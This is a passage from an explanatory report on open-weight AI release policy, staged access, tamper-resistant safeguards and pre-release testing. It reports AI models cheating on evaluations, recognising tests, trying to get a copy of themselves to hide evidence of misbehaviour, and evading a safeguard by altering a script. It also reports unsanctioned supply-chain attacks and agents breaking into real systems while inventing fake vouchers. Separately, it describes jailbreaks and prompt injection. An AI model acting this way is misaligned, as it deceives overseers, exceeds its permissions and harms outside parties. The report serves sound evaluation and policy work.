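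One remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. In the example, if the baseline were fixed at the starting level, the first model could be released at 4 points, but the second, at 8, could not.

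*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards. If a foreign company publishes an 8-point model, the rule would still stop a domestic company from publishing an equally capable one. The public would lose the benefits of a second model and gain little safety.

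Williams and colleagues argue, however, that a second model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. More people may use it, which matters for harms such as bad health advice, and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths.

Another remedy is to set an absolute limit on the dangerous capability of open models. With a limit of 10 points above the starting level, the first two models would pass and the third, at 12, would fail. Choosing the limit is the hard part. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers usually set limits on capability instead of estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. A limit of 10 points could therefore be too strict or too lax.

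One careless release could also lead several other developers to weaken their safeguards at once. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way.

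*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should never justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead compares open models with the closed frontier and reserves the most intensive testing for those that exceed it. This would focus testing on the releases that add the most risk. But the closed frontier also advances, so open models that stayed 4 months behind it would never get the most intensive tests, however dangerous they became.

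A rule could combine the two approaches. Developers could publish any model that is no more dangerous than those already available, but a more dangerous model would have to stay under an absolute limit. In the example, this would block the third developer's 12-point model while letting others publish 8-point models. But if a developer outside the rule published a 12-point model, everyone else could match it. The limit would therefore achieve little unless it also applied in China, where most of the strongest open models come from.

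## Can powerful models be released in stages or with lasting safeguards?

A developer whose model exceeds a limit on dangerous capabilities still has to decide what to do with it. The developer can widen access in stages and watch what happens, or try to build safeguards that keep working after other people have the weights.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and phishing emails, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let research groups at four institutions study the larger versions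 before their public release.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

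OpenAI also lost control of the schedule. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size and design, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own model for another two and a half months, although people could already get a similar one elsewhere.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic and OpenAI now stage releases according to who is asking and what they ask for. In spring 2026, Anthropic shared its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only with security partners, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Since Mythos 5, it has released each Mythos model alongside Fable, the public version with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) illustrates.

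Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked security questions and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. The verification programmes for Mythos 5.2 are open to organisations pursuing "beneficial applications" in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

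Access had widened by December 2026. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November Anthropic opened the model to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Ordinary customers also run into the filters less often. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

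OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to vetted users first, and later offered a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. Before OpenAI released a newer general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public on 17 November, SecureBio tested several versions of it with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI's outer filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

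This weakness would not have affected customers anyway, because the versions with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. But someone who stole the early version's weights would not have had to get past any filter. This kind of restricted access works only while the developer hosts the model, so Anthropic could not publish Fable's weights without in effect publishing Mythos.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

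A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to build the safeguards into the weights. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training text for words associated with dangerous biology, then used a second program to analyze the documents containing those words and select which to remove. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training, according to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues of open problems in making open-weight models safer.

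The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier protections that developers added after the main training.

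However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a textbook passage or scientific paper with the answer, because they could still read and apply facts they hadn't learned in training. A model connected to a search engine may find such a passage itself. Lacking knowledge of dangerous biology might make a model worse at finding and using the right papers, as laypeople are worse than experts at searching, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

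It is also unclear how well filtering works for frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien's models, and larger models may learn the same material from fewer of the documents the filter misses. OpenAI removed biological texts from gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found the filter ineffective. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was more thorough, but it also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biology students.

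Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro fits this pattern, since it remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training.

O'Brien and Stephen Casper worked on both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, so the review is not an independent endorsement. But it discusses the method's limits and describes the problem of information supplied by the user as unsolved.

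### Safeguards that resist alteration

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards survive later changes. The teams that invent these methods often report that the safeguards withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods had survived only several hundred training steps when outsiders tested them, and that methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

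A safeguard that withstands a few thousand training steps might not stop a serious attacker, because that much training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text could slow an attacker down, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much.

Well-meaning users can weaken safeguards too. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters may unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss such changes.

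Developers rarely check how their models behave after being altered. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. The test has no standard version, and a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another, so a developer could choose a test that its model passes.

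### Open and closed models as released

Most people who download a model don't try to remove its safeguards, so the unaltered version's behavior also matters. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares open and closed models. It covers 78 models and 17 tests. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

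One test measures vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers got Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to follow the hidden instructions 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, iAfrica reports. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

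Another test measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports even higher rates for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Keeping the weights private therefore does not ensure that a model won't cheat. Google had the best result for prompt injection as well as the worst for cheating.

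These results are most useful to a company choosing a model to read its email or write its software, because it wants a model that resists hidden instructions and is willing to install a better version. The tracker also measures how well safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A good score on that test is much less reassuring for an open model, because an attacker can alter the model before making the request. Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, but says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result for prompt injection suggests that the partnership did not lead to favourable treatment.

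### Evidence before each step

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers earn wider release by showing that a model is safe enough. Most current models might stay free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

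To move a model up a tier, the developer would need tests based on specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid. The developer could present the results as a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about the model's safety to the evidence for it. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. These bodies could also work with intelligence agencies, which have information about real attackers that they cannot publish. Developers would then run the releases.

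Setting the thresholds would be difficult even for experts who agree on the facts. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies report on AI and biological weapons with one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But they looked at different kinds of AI, and RAND considered the danger much more urgent. Two competent panels might therefore assign the same model to different tiers.

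Early stages also produce a biased sample of users. Casper and colleagues recommend gradual access because developers can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before the next step. This works well for accidents and ordinary faults but less well for deliberate misuse, because vetted researchers are the people least likely to attempt it. Moonshot let anyone use K3.1 Pro on its servers before it published the weights, which gave a more realistic sample, but that stage lasted less than two weeks.

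Engineers have looked for technical stages between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A developer could give users most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and nobody knows how much of a frontier model would have to stay hidden. The user's computer would also have to contact the server for every token, which would slow the model down. Alternatively, the developer could publish the weights in encrypted form and prepare each request. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, compared with K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion.

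### Waiting before release

A developer can also keep its best model on its own servers and publish the weights later. xAI did this with Grok 2.5, whose weights it released in August 2025, a month after it launched Grok 4. A developer could release the weights after a fixed delay, or once equivalent open models or adequate defences exist.

Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trail the leading models by 6 to 7 months in hacking. If that lag continues, a leading developer that publishes its model after three months gives attackers its hacking ability three or four months sooner than other open models would. If it waits a year, attackers gain almost nothing, because other open models are already better. But the public also gains little beyond a new subject for research and perhaps a cheaper option for some tasks.

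Delaying release until defences are ready is more promising, at least for hacking. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which worked with Anthropic on Firefox, as saying that each round with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler flaws. Even so, he said, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. This suggests a practical rule that developers publish an older model only after defenders have used its successor to find and fix the flaws the older one could exploit. The rule would not protect software that nobody maintains, or users who never install updates. Defences against biological weapons could take years, so applying the rule to them might amount to a ban on release.

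### Access, leaks and outsiders

Tiered access is unfair to people who need a model urgently or don't fit the categories. For example, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the guardrails of American models hampered Hugging Face's investigation in July. A verification programme would have helped only if the company had already joined or could have been approved within hours. Delaying a model's release treats outsiders more equally, because everyone can download it on the same day, but defenders have to use whatever the developer offers on its servers while they wait.

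A developer that chooses who gets access can also favour some users over others. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 for code scanning without joining the verification programme required of other organisations. This may be reasonable, since a code-scanning product is harder to misuse than the unrestricted model, but it also rewards the company's larger customers. American public agencies may also get access before foreign hospitals that run the same vulnerable software. Publishing the criteria for access and giving applicants a right of appeal would help.

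Leaks are the main weakness of the tier that lets vetted researchers download the weights. Suppose 100 institutions hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten institutions, it is about 10%. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues offered UK Biobank as a model for vetted access, but its volunteers' records later appeared for sale online. A developer could mark each copy differently, which might show who leaked it but would not recover the weights. Sandboxes avoid the problem because researchers never receive the weights.

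Neither staged release nor lasting safeguards can bind a developer that refuses to take part. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 stopped being useful once Gokaslan and Cohen replicated the model for $50,000. Copying a frontier model today costs far more, but several Chinese companies can already train models that are only months behind. A rule that lets developers publish once equivalent open models exist would adapt to this automatically, but it would also let the least careful developer determine when the others could publish.

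Models whose main danger is hacking should probably be released in stages. Vetted defenders would get the full model first, and the public would get a filtered, hosted version soon afterwards. The developer would release the weights once software makers had fixed the flaws the model can find. For models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, there is no comparable point at which release becomes safe, so the developer should keep the weights private and give researchers access through a sandbox.

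### Rules on open weights

The US government has considered restricting open weights and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked for a study of the subject, and in July 2024 the NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify them or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

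Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open release more strongly. It encourages open-source and open-weight models, partly because they could become worldwide standards, and leaves the decision to publish to the developer. It also promises to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer should keep its weights private.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

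| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |

Training Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Moonshot probably could not claim the exemption for Kimi K3.1 Pro, however many calculations its training took, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some businesses to obtain a separate agreement.

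The EU AI Act makes developers assess their own models and does not require official approval before release. A voluntary code published in July 2025 helps them comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code puts more weight for open models on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on the model. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but copies already downloaded would remain.

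In 2026 governments paid more attention to which countries open models come from and go to. The United States reportedly discussed banning Chinese models, and China drafted a rule on sharing models abroad.

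## How does a pre-release test work, and what can it show?

A developer that releases a model in stages needs evidence before each stage, and much of it comes from pre-release tests. Such a test can show that a dangerous capability exists, that testers looked for one and did not find it, or that a safeguard withstood a stated amount of effort to break it. It cannot certify a model as safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the science is too young for that.

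### From access to retest

Before testing a model, AISI asks for the version that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse requests. With only the customer version, testers could not tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. AISI also wants to switch off the developer's filters, fine-tune the model and talk to the developer's own testers.

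The testers then choose threats and work out how a particular skill could lead to harm. To study the threat from beginners, they can take prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI models. For hackers, they have to cover several kinds of hacking, because a model that is weak at one may be strong at another. AISI writes down its methods and drafts its report before it receives the model, so it has less room to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

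Testers then try to bring out the most that a model can do, a step called elicitation. They improve the prompts, fine-tune the model on similar problems and connect it to software tools. Practising on the tasks they later score would overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps practice tasks and scored tasks separate.

The simplest tasks are written questions. Another AI model usually grades the answers against an expert's marking guide. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where the model has to link many such steps. Specialists also question the model at length. In the most expensive studies, such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people attempt a task with and without AI. In AISI's early account, the automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report.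 If the results are worrying, experts do further work that can take several more weeks.

Scores on these tasks mean little without a human comparison. Testers have to decide whether to compare the model with experts or beginners, how long the people get and whether they may use the internet. A person with two days and a search engine is much harder to match than a person with an hour and no search engine.

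Testers also attack the version with full safeguards and tell the developer which attacks worked. The developer changes the model or its filters, and the testers try again. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra included such a round, after an early version rarely refused dangerous biology requests. A retest should include variations on the old attacks, because the developer may have blocked only the wording that the testers reported.

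### What testers can see

Many testers see only what a model writes and does. Others also get its reasoning, its internal numbers or the developer's records.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | Whether the model completes a task, and what it refuses | Why it acted as it did, and whether it held back |
| Written reasoning and internal numbers | Whether it planned to cheat or suspected a test | Reasoning that it doesn't write down, or that nobody can yet interpret |
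| The developer's documents and staff | How the company uses the model, and what has gone wrong | Whatever the company leaves out or has not noticed |

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI also described incidents from inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A set of coding tasks would probably not have revealed these attempts.

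METR could not check whether OpenAI's monitoring had missed something worse. METR found the reported incidents somewhat reassuring, because they were fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught them. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. Finding out whether the model had actually improved would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not include.

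OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something. AISI's range The Last Ones, which it later used to compare open and closed models, is a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

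The success rate appears to have doubled in a month, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10, from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap widely. The newer version may well have been better, but a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time even if both versions were equally good.

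Counting completed steps shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. The April version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero if testers had recorded only whether each attempt succeeded.

The May version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that no model had done so before. The April version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that simulation, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

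Both ranges lacked active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. This range has stronger protections and no deliberate weakness. The model has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research network. AISI spent five months on the range and did not expect any public model to complete it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

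On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Such one-sided results are informative even with few runs, since 12 out of 12 fits only true success rates above about 74%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

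Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because a router error let the models reach internal computers from the start, although the models had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved the models' results.

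The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable about what the models can do in this simulation, but it doesn't set a minimum for their success against a real company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided.

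### What a model does unasked

A model may be able to attack a network but never do so unless asked. Testers therefore also study its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install.

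Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another, larger simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's behaviour led to 34 serious warnings, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case GPT-6 Astra altered a script to get round a safeguard. The two results are compatible, because AISI looked at one kind of attack, while the larger simulation covered many kinds of misbehaviour. But a developer that published only one of them could make GPT-6 Astra look safer or more dangerous than its predecessor, depending on which it chose.

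### Three scores for one model

The scoring rule can change a test's result even when the runs are the same. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

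GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
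| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the testers leave those three tasks out.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill that it did not show. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

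METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, mainly because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may be right, but it is based largely on evidence from outside METR's own test.

Old test questions can also distort a score, because a model may have seen the answers during training. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about this, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. The results on the new version are therefore much better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

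### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 100 independent test runs. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would still pass this test about 5% of the time. Testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. In a million similar uses, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 failures.

If a model has no failures in n runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 30,000 runs of a single scenario would cost about $5 million. Short tasks are much cheaper, but they leave out the long chains of decisions in which an agent might go wrong.

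The simulation with 54,218 tasks shows how easily a small test can miss a problem. GPT-6 Astra averaged about one serious warning per 1,600 tasks. If the warnings were independent, a test with 100 tasks would have had about a 94% chance of finding none.

The calculation also assumes that the runs do not affect one another. During an AISI test in July 2026, one agent left instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. When this happens, one failure can lead to many, and the number of runs overstates the amount of evidence. Real users will also try things that the testers did not think of, and even a very large test does not cover those.

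A test may also find nothing because elicitation was weak. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A tester with a limit of 10 million might have reported that the model could not finish the attack.

When testers report that they did not find a capability, they should also state how hard they looked for it. Irregular tests models for security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular describes its test setup, so readers can see the conditions under which the model failed. This result does not show that GPT-6 Astra would fail with more time or different tools.

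Developers can also act on inconclusive tests. In August, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. It tightened its controls without waiting for proof. This is sensible when a mistake could cause serious harm, though a company that treated every uncertain result as a danger would rarely release anything.

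### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or hide a skill. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade it. Partly because of this problem, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

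Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. If it believes a network is imaginary, it may attack a computer it would have left alone in real use. AISI does not know how far the agents in its July test believed they were in a fictional scenario, and its analysis so far has given mixed results.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is honest. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models on what their reasoning should look like, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. OpenAI still says that testers need methods beyond reading the reasoning. More realistic tests would also help. Testers could copy a company's actual software and messages, for example, though this would be expensive and raise privacy problems.

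### How long a safeguard holds

AISI tests safeguards by trying to break them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the question until it complied. The team also took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. By then, AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

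The six-hour figure is useful only alongside the attackers' skill and tools. An amateur without AISI's program might need weeks or never succeed. But the first person to break a safeguard can publish the method, and everyone else then needs only minutes. A good report therefore includes the number of attackers, the time they spent, the tools they used, and whether one method worked on many kinds of request.

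Tests that use single questions can miss attacks that unfold over a conversation. According to Business Standard, a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 gives the example of a user planning a romance scam. The user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

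The graders make mistakes too. An AI grader may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions. Counting refusals instead gives a model credit for turning away people with good reasons to ask. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, even though it would not have helped Hugging Face in July.

### Before and after the test

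Testers often have little time. AISI ran Zero Energy on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. AISI found a striking capability in those four days because it had prepared the range in advance. A trial with human volunteers would have needed more time, as would continuing to search after a first attempt had found nothing. AISI published the result two weeks after the release.

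Testers can gain time by testing an earlier version of the model, but the final version may differ in ways that matter. Mythos Preview kept its name between April and May, but the newer version completed a range that the older one could not. Even if the weights stay the same, a developer can add web search, a longer memory or an option to fine-tune the model. Outsiders may also find better ways to use it. AISI therefore recommends testing before release and again after large changes.

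A test just before release also comes too late for risks inside the company. Staff may already have used the model for weeks to write software, run experiments or train other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers will have. An agent that deletes data or copies weights within the company can do harm even if the public never gets the model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. To catch these risks, somebody would have to test the model before employees give it access to important systems, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

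### Harm caused by the tests

In 2026 the tests themselves caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that the test computers had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, and that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The rate of about one case in 47,000 runs is a poor estimate of the risk, because many of the runs may have had no route to the internet.

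The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, says four leading developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation between July and October. About half of the cases reached an outside party.

AISI also had an incident, during 122 runs of a hacking task with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

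AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters so that the models could show their full ability. The agents had a list of networks they were allowed to attack, but nobody had told them how they could and could not use the open internet, according to OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents broke the rules even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

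The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them only when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and it then stopped all the runs within an hour. A score for the hacking task would not have shown what the agents had done, so testers also need to read the records of how a model reached its result.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring each test as it ran and changed how it designs tasks (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It could then resume most of its work, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

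American agencies also published voluntary guidance on securing test environments on 16 October, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The Australian government followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends giving agents few permissions and passwords that soon expire, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns testers not to rely on instructions in the prompt to control an agent.

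These precautions make tests safer but can also make them less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model may do worse in a closed network than it would if an attacker were using it. Testers can put copies of common tools inside the network, but they have to guess which ones the model will try to use.

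## Who should test, and should they be able to stop a release?

METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it but had no power to stop the release. Most outside testers work on similar terms. The developer decides what they may see, often has a say in what they publish, and can ignore their advice. A government that wants independent testing can change any of these terms, and also has to decide who should do the testing.

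### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
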